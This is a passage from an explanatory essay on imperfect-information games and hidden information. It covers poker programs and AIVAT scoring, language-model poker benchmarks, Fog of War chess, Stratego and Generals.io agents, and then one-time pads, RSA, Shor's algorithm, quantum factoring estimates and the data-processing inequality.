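The AIVAT method extends this idea to a whole hand. It estimates how much each new card helped or hurt a player and subtracts the estimate from the score. It does the same for the random choices of a program whose strategy is known. These corrections average to zero even if the estimates are poor, so they do not favour either side. AIVAT also averages the score over all the cards the program could have held when it made the same bets, since the opponent could not see them and would have acted the same way. According to *AIVAT* (2016), the method cuts the standard deviation to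 about a third and the number of hands needed to about a tenth, so the example would need about 16,000 hands instead of 160,000.

### Programs against professionals

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The two-player version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ possible positions, so no program can store a strategy for all of them. The first programs to beat professionals at it computed part of their strategy during play.

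DeepStack looked a few moves ahead at each decision and used a neural network to estimate the value of the positions beyond. Between decisions, it kept a probability for each hand it could have and an estimate of how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand they could have. Before any shared cards appear, an opponent can have only 1,225 pairs of cards, far fewer than the possible hidden arrangements in Fog of War chess or Stratego. Libratus computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then a more detailed one for the rest of each hand during play. Its successor Pluribus did something similar for six players. Both programs computed their initial strategies with forms of CFR that sample parts of the game instead of going through all of it, as *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* describes.

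| Program and year of match | Opponents | Hands | Margin (big blinds per 100 hands) | How the organisers reduced luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 49 | AIVAT |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 specialists in the two-player game | 120,000 | 14.7 | Dealing the same cards twice, with the sides swapped |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 | AIVAT |

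The DeepStack match shows how much the scoring method matters. *DeepStack* (2017) reports an ordinary margin of 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, a little over four standard errors from zero. With AIVAT, the margin was 48.6, more than 20 standard errors from zero. The ordinary result implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 big blinds per hand. With that much variation, detecting an edge of 0.05 big blinds per hand would take a million hands, instead of the 160,000 in the example above.

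Libratus played for 20 days in January 2017 against four professionals competing for a share of $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). The professionals worked in pairs. When one played a deal, a partner in another room played the same deal with Libratus's cards, so good cards helped both sides equally. Libratus had a smaller margin than DeepStack, but this doesn't show that it was weaker, because its opponents specialised in the two-player game and the two programs did not play each other.

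The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Brown and Sandholm, who built both Libratus and Pluribus, reported a standard error of 2.5 for its margin of 4.8, so even after luck reduction the result was slightly less than two standard errors from zero. Equilibrium play also protects a player less when there are more than two players. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, one player can move winnings from one opponent to the other without any of the three leaving equilibrium, so a player can follow an equilibrium strategy and still do worse because of another player's choices.

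### Language models and specialised programs in 2026

Provost and colleagues work for GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training software. Their program, GTO Wizard AI, approximates an equilibrium and computes its strategy during play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, which won the last annual competition for poker programs, held in 2018, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. The company now lets researchers test their programs against it in two-player no-limit hold'em.

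The language models in their tests each played 5,000 hands. They received the cards and betting history as text and could not use calculators or other tools. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) later tested newer models against the same opponent, with and without written guidance from expert players. The table combines both sets of results. All results except Slumbot's are adjusted for luck with AIVAT, and the margins are one standard error.

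| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (big blinds per 100 hands) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with PokerSkill | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| PokerSkill's rules without a language model | −13.2 ± 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| Slumbot | −19.4 ± 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 |
| Folding whenever possible | −64.6 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 13.1 |

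These losses come from poor play, not from the hidden cards. Both players lack the same kind of information and take turns acting first, so a perfect player would at least break even on average. GPT-4 would have lost less than half as much by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost almost 90% less than GPT-4, though it couldn't see its opponent's cards either.

PokerSkill also reduces the loss without revealing any hidden cards. Its software labels the situation by the strength of the hand, the shared cards and the earlier betting, then selects the relevant advice and limits the model to a few reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost 7.5 fewer big blinds per 100 hands (about 2.3 standard errors). The rules alone did no better than GPT-5.5 alone, so the improvement needed both. PokerSkill does not run a solver, a program that computes equilibrium strategies,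 during play, so Li and colleagues describe it as solver-free. But the experts who wrote the advice had studied solvers' results, so solvers had already done some of the computation for the model.

Li and colleagues also conclude that models with PokerSkill outperform Slumbot, since the models lose less than Slumbot does to the same opponent. The comparison is indirect, as they acknowledge, because the models did not play Slumbot. A player that does better than Slumbot against one opponent may still lose to Slumbot.

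Some of the models' mistakes were basic. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. Claude Opus 4.6 once described its hand as a worthless king and queen when it had a seven and a four, which combined with the shared cards to make a full house, a very strong hand.

The models also gave away information through their betting. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it reraised only with its very best hands and called with most of the others. An opponent who noticed this could take each reraise as a sign of a strong hand, much as in Kuhn poker when the second player never bluffs. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) likewise argues that a language model can explain poker fluently and accurately while failing to choose actions at the right frequencies.

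The results above probably understate this weakness. Provost and colleagues distinguish actions that lose money even against an equilibrium player from actions that are reasonable but chosen too often or too rarely. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent, so their test penalises only the first type. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every game to one who notices the pattern. An opponent that studied the models' habits could therefore win more from them than GTO Wizard AI does.

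*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found a similar gap in two simpler games, limit hold'em and a small game called Leduc hold'em. A program using CFR+, the faster version of CFR, beat every language model in the comparison, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. GPT-4o won chips from two programs that did not aim for an equilibrium and lost to a third such program.

Luck still distorts the raw scores. GPT-5.4 finished its 5,000 hands against one of the strongest programs in the world ahead by 29 big blinds per 100 hands, but after the AIVAT adjustment for luck, its result was a loss of 17.8, with a standard error of 3.7. Claude Opus 4.6 also came out ahead in chips, by 21 big blinds per 100 hands, but lost after the adjustment.

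Luck can also decide tournaments between language models. In a five-day event with nine models, OpenAI's o3 finished with the most chips (TechRadar, *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 (tbreak, *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*). If the standard deviation is 10 big blinds per hand, a player's average has a standard error of about 14 big blinds per 100 hands even after 5,000 hands, which is nearly three times a strong professional's usual profit. A larger comparison, Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, had 17 models play 20,000 hands at tables of ten and rated GPT-5.2 highest. Its ranking compares the models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how far any of them is from equilibrium play.

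A language model could also write a poker program instead of choosing each action itself. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to write such programs and refine them over five stages, then entered the programs in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best. The tournament compared the programs only with one another, so it does not show whether any of them could compete with GTO Wizard AI. But a model that can write and run its own version of CFR would not have to work out the right frequencies without code, which the models in the other tests did badly.

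## Fog of War chess and Stratego: playing with most of the board hidden

A poker player can list every hand the opponent might have, but in some board games the possible positions number in the billions. Fog of War chess uses the ordinary board, pieces and moves, but players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can legally move to. Nobody announces checks, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king. A player whose every move exposes the king to capture loses instead of drawing.

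### A rook is no longer enough

In ordinary chess, a king and rook can always beat a lone king if they move first. Stannat (2026) proved that this fails under Fog of War rules, even when White, the player with the rook, knows where Black's king starts. White has no guaranteed win if it is White's turn and Black's king is on any of the sixteen central squares (c3 to f6) and not under attack.

To be certain of capturing the Black king, White must attack its square and every square it could move to. A king and a rook can do this only when the Black king is at the edge of the board, so White must first drive it there. In the position below, White's king (K) guards the three squares above the Black king (k), and the rook (R) attacks the whole third rank. It is Black's turn, and the Black king has to step down to the second rank.

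```
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
5  .  .  .  K  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
3  .  .  .  k  .  .  .  R
2  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

In ordinary chess, White would see where the Black king went and respond. Here White cannot see the second rank. After White moves its king to d4 and Black moves again, the Black king could be on d2 or e2, among other squares. If it is on d2, moving the rook to h2 forces it to the edge, because White's king guards c3, d3 and e3. If it is on e2, the same rook move lets it escape to f3, back in the central block.

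Stannat goes through White's other moves in the same way. After each one, the Black king may be on a square from which it can return to the centre, capture a piece or remain in a group of squares that White cannot narrow down. No plan works against all of these possibilities, so even a player with unlimited computing power could not find one.

A king and queen can still force a win, as can a king and two rooks. White keeps the queen next to its king, so the Black king cannot capture the queen without being captured itself. The two White pieces move across the board together, confining the Black king to fewer and fewer ranks until it has no safe move. With two rooks, White's pieces protect one another in a similar way. These proofs do not account for the rule that ends a game in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stannat suspects that the queen method takes longer than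 that, while the two-rook method should be fast enough.

### A guaranteed win and a probable one

Since a guaranteed win must work however lucky Black is, Stannat's proof can assume that Black always guesses right. A real player with a king on e2 would not see the rook arrive on h2 and might not step to f3. White may therefore win this endgame often, but Stannat does not calculate how often. The theorem doesn't rule out a randomised strategy that wins almost every time. If White could repeat a 50% guess without risk, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in about 99.9% of games. In practice, White can lose the rook after a wrong guess, and the 50-move rule limits the number of attempts.

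An endgame with only the two kings is an immediate draw in ordinary chess. Under Fog of War rules, a player whose king is near the edge can lose, as Zhang and Sandholm (2026) show in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. In their example, it is White's turn and both players know where the kings are.

```
   a  b  c  d
8  k  .  .  .
7  .  .  .  .
6  .  .  K  .
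```

White moves its king to b6 or c7 at random. Black can see neither square and has to move its king. If White is on b6, only b8 is safe, and if White is on c7, only a7 is safe. Black can only guess, so White captures the king on the next move half the time. When Black guesses right, its king is still at the edge with White's king two squares away, and White still has some chance of winning. With the best play, White therefore wins more than half of these games, although no strategy guarantees a win.

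### What each player thinks the other knows

Most of Zhang and Sandholm's paper is about Obscuro, a program that plays the full game. They calculate that a player's information set can contain about two billion positions. This happens when both sides lock their pawns together in the first eight moves and then rearrange their other eight pieces in the three ranks behind them. Real games almost never come close to that number, because players try to see more of the board. In a sample of 1,000 games, Obscuro had an average of about 17,000 possible positions to consider, although the number can rise from hundreds to millions and fall back within a few moves.

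To choose a move, a player needs more than a list of possible positions. A bluff works only if the opponent thinks the threat may be real, so the player also has to consider which positions the opponent thinks possible, what the opponent thinks the player thinks possible, and so on. A fact is *common knowledge* if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. To find every position that common knowledge allows, one can start with a player's information set and add every position that the opponent could not tell apart from at least one position in it. One then adds every position that the first player could not tell apart from at least one of the new ones, and keeps alternating between the two players until no new positions appear.

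Earlier poker programs could work with this whole common-knowledge set, which in two-player hold'em contains at most 1.6 million pairs of hands. In the example with the locked pawns, it contains about 4 × 10¹⁸ positions, because the pieces on both sides can vary. It is also hard to tell which positions belong to the set. For example, Zhang and Sandholm connect two dissimilar-looking positions through a chain of nine steps, each linking two positions that one of the players cannot tell apart. Both positions arise after only two moves by each side, but Black's queen has come out to the edge of the board in one and has not moved in the other.

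### How Obscuro chooses a move

Obscuro never builds the common-knowledge set. On each turn, it follows these steps:

1. It updates its list of all the positions that fit what it has seen and picks up to a few hundred of them at random.
2. It builds a tree of possible continuations from these positions and from its calculations on the previous move. It keeps positions that, as far as it knows, the opponent might believe to be the real one, and drops those that matter only through longer chains of beliefs.
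3. It approximates an equilibrium for this smaller game, or *subgame*, with a variant of the regret-minimisation method used in poker. At the same time, it extends the tree along the moves that look most relevant. Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, estimates the value of the positions at the ends of the branches as if all the pieces were visible.
4. When time runs out, it chooses at random among at most three moves, and only if its calculations suggest that randomising is safe. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest probability.

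The second step makes the calculation possible, but it leaves Obscuro's play with no guarantee of being close to equilibrium. A dropped position can still affect which move is best, and Zhang and Sandholm had already found a case where an earlier version of the method made a strategy worse.

Some randomness is necessary, because an opponent who could predict every move would in effect see the whole board. Suppose White opens by moving a pawn to c4 and Black replies with a pawn to d5. White's queen can go to a4 and attack the Black king along a diagonal. Black can't see the queen, and if Black doesn't block the diagonal, White captures the king on the next move. White should do this only rarely, and usually bring out a knight to threaten the pawn on d5 instead. Black has no reply that deals with both threats, and Zhang and Sandholm estimate that White gains almost a full pawn on average by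 mixing the two moves.

Too much randomness also does harm. The equilibrium calculation is unfinished when time runs out, and some of its probabilities are only temporary fluctuations. Obscuro, which limits how much it randomises, scored 70.2% over 1,000 games against a copy of itself without those limits.

### Obscuro's matches

Zhang and Sandholm tested Obscuro against their 2021 program, the strongest before Obscuro, and against people at the usual time limit of three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. In the table's scores, a draw counts as half a win.

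| Opponent | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program from 2021 | 1,000 | 834 | 33 | 133 | 85.1% |
| People rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| Top-ranked player, rated 2318 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80% |

The second row leaves out 17 games, such as those in which a player disconnected or clearly lost on purpose. The match against the top-ranked player lasted two days, so that player could study the first ten games overnight. The match is good evidence that Obscuro is the stronger player, but not of how much stronger. If the games were independent, the 95% interval for Obscuro's win rate would run from about 56% to 94%.

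The 2021 program lost to Obscuro although both could see the same amount of the board under the rules. Much of its weakness must therefore have come from computation rather than from the hidden pieces. The improvement did not depend only on Stockfish's knowledge of chess. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's estimates with a crude formula based on material and the number of visible squares, the new program still scored 55% against the old one over 10,000 games. The new program also ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

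### DeepNash and Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four rows nearest them on a 10×10 board, then they take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces, and usually the lower-ranking one leaves the board. Capturing the enemy's Flag wins the game. The hidden pieces can have more than 10³³ arrangements, far too many for a program to keep a complete list the way Obscuro does.

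DeepMind (2022) introduced DeepNash, a program it said had mastered Stratego. DeepNash learned by playing against itself, with a training method designed to settle near an equilibrium, and chose its moves without searching ahead. It won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and reached the site's all-time top three.

DeepNash's results on Gravon overstated its strength, according to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. By 2022, most players had left Gravon for other sites, and DeepNash's opponents there were far below the top human level. They also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit again. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

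Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, Ataraxos, which also learned by playing against itself. It uses one neural network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Training makes both networks more likely to repeat choices that led to wins. The strategies can swing back and forth during such training, as they can with regret minimisation in poker. Ataraxos limits these swings with a penalty for straying too far from random play. The penalty and the size of each change start large and shrink together, so the program improves quickly at first and keeps improving later.

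A third network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. It learns how a piece's movements relate to its identity from the training games, where the true identities are known. Before each move in a match, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements from this network and plays out the candidate moves in them, looking 40 turns ahead. It then raises the probability of the moves that led to better positions and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. This takes about 1.3 seconds and doesn't require a list of all possible positions or a common-knowledge set.

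In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and been ranked first for over 600 weeks. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer received extra money for each win or draw, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's world championship.

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices, based partly on one of its developers' memory of how long training took. Cheaper hardware and faster software explain only part of the difference, since Ataraxos also needed only about a thirtieth as many training games. The two programs have never played each other. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works.

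The tests of Ataraxos also show how much a player can learn from moves that reveal no piece directly. Sokota and colleagues tried a version that assumed the opponent arranges and moves the pieces at random. It rated about 70 Elo points lower, which would mean a score of about 40% against the full version, although the ratings' margins of error overlap slightly. Both versions had the same observations, so any difference in strength comes from what they inferred. A player that interprets moves badly faces more uncertainty than the hidden pieces alone would cause.

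### Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players build armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Players see only the squares they own and the squares next to them, but a public scoreboard shows each side's total army and territory. Both players move at the same time, once every half second.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for this game in seven days on four graphics processors. One network played both sides and learned only from wins and losses, without human games. On the public site, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games in two months and finished first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first result leaves almost no doubt that the agent is the stronger player, but the second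 is less conclusive because the lower confidence limit for the agent's win rate against that player is only 51%.

Straka and colleagues also found a part of the network that seems to track the opponent's hidden base. They divided the board into 64 patches and recorded which patch this part weighted most heavily.

| Stage of the game | Heaviest weight on the correct patch | On the correct patch or next to it |
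|---|---|---|
| Before the armies meet | 3% | 23% |
| After they meet, with the base still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| After the base becomes visible | 94% | 99% |

A random guess would pick the correct patch 1.6% of the time. In one game, the weight became more concentrated even though the agent had seen nothing new. Straka and colleagues suggest that not being attacked may have made nearby locations less likely, just as not seeing the goal was informative in Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor. Straka and colleagues do not show that the agent relies on this part of the network when it chooses a move.

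Some of the agent's advantage may come from speed. Each turn lasts only half a second, and a program can count armies and plan routes in that time more reliably than a person can. The match results do not separate this advantage from better guesses about what is in the fog.

### Superhuman is not the same as optimal

In the first version of *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025), Sokota and colleagues called Ataraxos's level "vastly superhuman", which is a comparison with people, not with perfect play. Measuring how close a program is to perfect play requires knowing how much a perfect opponent could win from it. Researchers have calculated that this amount is tiny for the poker program Cepheus. Fog of War chess, Stratego and Generals.io are too large for the same calculation, so the evidence of how well programs play them comes mainly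 from matches.

A win rate alone doesn't show whether losses came from bad luck or mistakes. Suppose half of all matches in a game come down to a 50-50 guess that no skill can improve. A perfect player who won all the others would score 75%. In a game without luck, a player who lost a quarter of the matches through mistakes would also score 75%. In an online discussion of DeepNash, *deepmind on stratego an imperfect information game*, one commenter argued that even when nothing is hidden, programs spend a long stage of development beating people 60% to 99% of the time. A score in that range is therefore not a sign that a program has reached the limit set by missing information.

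A win rate means little without knowing who the opponents were, as the two Stratego programs show. DeepNash won 84% of its games on Gravon, and Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer, counting draws as half wins. Because the later program did as well against a much stronger player, 84% cannot have been the most that hidden pieces allow. Both programs also played attendees at the world championships, where DeepNash won 68% of its games in 2023 and Ataraxos won 95% in 2025. The opponents again differed, but the gap is large.

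Ataraxos's results in Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant with eight pieces per player, are harder to interpret. A version that chose moves without search scored 55% against Niemeijer over 50 games, and the full program scored 67% over another 50. Sokota and colleagues say luck affects single games more in Barrage than in classic Stratego, which would explain why the full program scored lower than the 85% it had in the classic game. But its score would also be lower if Ataraxos played Barrage less well, or if Niemeijer was closer to perfect in the simpler game. The improvement from 55% to 67% is only about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

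More direct evidence comes from matches Zhang and Sandholm ran between copies of Obscuro, in which one copy had twice as much time per move but saw no more of the board. A copy with an eighth of a second per move scored 56.4% against one with a sixteenth. The gains shrank at longer times, but a copy with 16 seconds still scored 52.3% against one with 8, about the same as for the previous two doublings. Each match had 10,000 games, enough to make such small differences reliable. At 8 seconds per move, Obscuro was therefore still losing some games for lack of computing time.

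Sokota and colleagues likewise name specific ways to improve Ataraxos. Its search makes only one adjustment to the strategy it learned in training, so extra time can help only up to a point. Its networks also receive summaries of earlier moves instead of learning from the full sequence. In the researchers' tests, networks that track the sequence estimated hidden pieces much better for the same amount of computing. The researchers saw no similar gain in the networks that choose moves, because the larger networks were too slow to train.

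None of this shows how much a lack of computation still limits these programs. Small gains from extra time could mean that a program is close to the best possible play, or only that its method can't improve much further. Obscuro could search for much longer and still be wrong about positions that it dropped from its calculations.

Explaining why a program lost a particular game is even harder. When Obscuro played 10,000 games against itself, ten ended within six moves per side. In all ten, either Black left its king open to an enemy queen on the diagonal described above, or White did so on the matching diagonal on its own side of the board. Zhang and Sandholm think that most or all of these games are probably consistent with perfect play, although leaving the king open would look like a terrible blunder to someone who could see the whole board. Their reason is that a perfect player would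 sometimes accept a small risk of losing at once. They make a similar point about Obscuro's match with the top-ranked player, in which most games were decided when one side lost a piece because it did not know where the enemy pieces were.

Checking such a judgement requires knowing the best strategy given only what the losing player had seen. For the small Minesweeper position, listing six possible layouts was enough. In these games, the answer also depends on how often a perfect opponent would attack, and nobody has calculated that for the full game. Hindsight does not help, since even perfect players lose. If two perfect players took turns moving first, each would score 50% on average, and the loser of every decisive game would have made no mistake.

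## Ciphers, quantum computers and planning: what hardware can change

In games as large as Stratego, nobody has separated the losses caused by hidden pieces from those caused by too little computing. The two limits are much easier to tell apart in ciphers. An eavesdropper who intercepts a message encrypted with a one-time pad lacks the information to read it, however powerful their computer is. With RSA, the eavesdropper has all the necessary information, but nobody knows how to recover the message in a reasonable time with an ordinary computer.

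### The one-time pad

A cipher combines a message with a secret key to produce a ciphertext, and the receiver uses a key to recover the message. Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* repeats Kerckhoffs's 1883 advice to assume that an eavesdropper knows everything about a cipher except the key.

In a one-time pad, the key is a random string as long as the message, and the sender uses it only once. Suppose the letters A to Z stand for the numbers 0 to 25. To encrypt STAY with the random key QKRB, the sender adds the letters pair by pair, starting again from 0 after 25. S (18) plus Q (16) makes 34, which becomes 8, or I. The full result is IDRZ. An eavesdropper could try all 456,976 four-letter keys, but each would give a different message, so the results would include every four-letter word.

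| Possible message | Key that turns it into IDRZ |
|---|---|
| STAY | QKRB |
| MOVE | WPWV |
| HIDE | BVOV |

Suppose the eavesdropper already thought the message was STAY with 70% probability and MOVE with 30%. Each word produces IDRZ with exactly one key, so the ciphertext is equally likely in both cases. Bayes' rule leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the expected log loss is 0.88 bits before and after the interception.

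Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved the general result in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A cipher has *perfect secrecy* if P(m | c) = P(m) for every message m and ciphertext c. Suppose there are n equally likely keys, and exactly one of them turns any given message into any given ciphertext. Then

P(c | m) = 1/n for every message m

P(c) = Σₘ P(m) × 1/n = 1/n

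P(m | c) = P(m) × P(c | m) ÷ P(c) = P(m)

The textbook *Cryptography* also proves the converse for ciphers with n messages, n keys and n ciphertexts. Under perfect secrecy, every message must be able to produce every ciphertext, because otherwise some ciphertext would rule out a message. Each key turns a message into only one ciphertext, so a message needs a different key for each of the n ciphertexts. Since there are only n keys, exactly one key turns a given message into a given ciphertext. For a given ciphertext, each message needs a different key, and perfect secrecy requires all the messages to be equally likely to produce it, so the keys must be equally likely too. Similar counting shows that any perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many keys as messages, so its keys can't be shorter than its messages.

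The protection fails if the sender reuses the key. Suppose the sender also encrypts HOLD with QKRB, which gives XYCE. An eavesdropper who guesses that the first message was MOVE can decrypt the second ciphertext with the key that guess implies, WPWV. The result is BJGJ, so the guess is probably wrong. QKRB turns both ciphertexts into English words. With longer messages, fewer keys produce sensible text in both, and a computer can search for them. Reusing the key gives the eavesdropper the missing information, so recovering the messages becomes mostly a computing problem.

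### RSA and Shor's algorithm

A one-time pad requires the sender and receiver to share a key in advance. RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, removes this requirement. The receiver picks two secret primes and publishes their product, N, and a second number, e. With the primes 7 and 11, for example, N is 77 and e can be 7. To encrypt the number 2, a sender raises it to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 51. The receiver raises 51 to the power 43, again keeps the remainder, and gets 2.

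The private number 43 works because 7 × 43 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 60, which is (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) for the primes 7 and 11. Anyone who can factor 77 into those primes can therefore calculate the private number. The public key fits only one pair of primes, so a perfect reasoner with unlimited time would give that pair a probability of 100%. In forecasting terms, the information limit is zero and the whole loss comes from the computation limit.

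Real keys are far longer. In RSA-2048, a common version, N has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. No known method lets an ordinary computer factor such a number in a reasonable time, but nobody has proved that such a method can't exist.

Peter Shor found a fast method for quantum computers in 1994. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, illustrate it with N = 77:

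1. The computer picks a random number that shares no factor with 77, such as 18.
2. It finds the smallest power of 18 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77. This power, called the order, is 30.
3. It halves the order and finds that 18¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 43.
4. It computes the largest number that divides both 77 and 42 (43 − 1), which is 7, and the largest that divides both 77 and 44 (43 + 1), which is 11.

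The last step works because 18³⁰ − 1 equals (18¹⁵ − 1) × (18¹⁵ + 1). 77 divides this product but neither factor, so each factor is divisible by one of the two primes. At least half of all starting numbers work, but some fail. For example, the order of 15 is 5, which is odd, so the computer has to pick again. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) checks the mathematics for RSA-2048 with a proof assistant, software that verifies each logical step.

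Only the second step needs a quantum computer. A quantum bit, or *qubit*, can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Each value has an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of measuring that value. Fourteen qubits can hold all the exponents from 0 to 16,383 in superposition, and the computer can calculate the remainder for all of them in one run. Measuring the qubits then would reveal only one exponent. But because the remainders repeat every 30 exponents, an operation called the quantum Fourier transform can cancel most amplitudes except those near multiples of 16,384 ÷ 30, or about 546. If the measurement gives 3,823, then 3,823 ÷ 16,384 is very close to 7/30, and an ordinary calculation recovers the order, 30. If it gives 3,277, the fraction is close to 6/30, which reduces to 1/5, so the calculation doesn't recover the 30 and the computer has to run again.

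### How large a quantum computer RSA-2048 needs

Physical qubits make errors so often that a computer needs many of them to store one reliable "logical" qubit. Recent designs for breaking RSA-2048 need about 1,400 logical qubits and billions of operations. The number of physical qubits depends mainly on how the design corrects errors. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated 20 million. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, cut this to under a million through better methods alone, keeping the same hardware assumptions.

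Three estimates from 2026 are lower still. Webster, Berent and colleagues, in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, used denser error-correcting codes, which need connections between distant qubits. Cain, Xu and colleagues, in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, based their estimate on atoms that lasers hold and move. Pappalardo and colleagues assumed superconducting "cat" qubits, which rarely flip between 0 and 1 and so need correction mainly for another type of error.

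| Estimate | Physical qubits | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026, fast design | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026, small design | 11,000–14,000 | Years |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

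Iceberg Quantum, where Webster and colleagues work, lowered its estimate in October 2026 to 72,000 qubits and 3.7 days. In November, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) reduced the number of Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations, by 15% with 1,461 logical qubits and by 46% with 1,806. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a language model to search for more efficient circuits.

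These calculations are for machines that don't exist. Cain and colleagues say the largest demonstration of error-corrected computing with atoms used about 500 qubits. Other experiments have trapped 6,100 atoms but have not computed with them. Pappalardo and colleagues work for Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits, and their estimate assumes that each qubit lasts about 100 years without flipping. The company's qubits have so far averaged 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If qubits lasted about an hour, the estimate would rise to 45,000 qubits.

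An eavesdropper can store RSA messages now and decrypt them if a large enough quantum computer becomes available, because the stored data already determine their contents. Storing one-time-pad messages would not help, because even after trying every key on a quantum computer, the eavesdropper would have no way to recognise the right one.

### Why processing cannot add information

The *data-processing inequality* states this in general form. Let X be the hidden state, Y the observation and Z anything a computer calculates from Y, with or without random numbers of its own. Then

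I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof is short. Once Y is known, Z adds nothing about X, so Y and Z together contain exactly as much information about X as Y alone. They also contain at least as much as Z alone, so Z can't contain more than Y.

In the example with two types of coin, one toss gives 0.53 bits of information about the type, and no analysis of that toss can give more. For a one-time pad, the ciphertext gives 0 bits about the message, so anything calculated from it also gives 0 bits. An RSA public key contains complete information about its primes, and factoring it makes that information usable without adding to it.

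Software can appear to break the rule when it draws on other observations. A program that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate may produce crisp digits because it has learned from other photographs what digits usually look like. That knowledge can improve a guess. But if two plates would have produced the same blur and were equally likely beforehand, sharpening can't show which one was photographed.

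A similar rule, *Holevo's bound*, covers information stored in qubits. Describing the state of n qubits can take 2ⁿ amplitudes, which suggests that a few hundred qubits could hold an enormous library. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that they can't deliver one. If a sender encodes a message X in a quantum state and the receiver's measurement gives Y, then

I(X; Y) ≤ S(ρ) − Σₓ p(x) S(ρₓ)

Here ρₓ is the state for message x, p(x) is the probability of that message, ρ is the average state and S is the quantum version of entropy. For n qubits, the right-hand side is never more than n bits. (If the sender and receiver already share entangled qubits, whose measurement results are linked, each qubit sent can convey two bits, but the receiver then measures two qubits for each one sent.)

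Holevo's bound on the information that can be retrieved from n qubits can be lower than n bits. Suppose a sender encodes a random bit as either 0 or an equal superposition of 0 and 1. These states overlap, so no measurement can always tell them apart. The bound for this one qubit is 0.60 bits, and the best measurement extracts only 0.40. Quantum storage therefore cannot recover facts that nobody recorded.

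### Why planning with hidden facts is hard

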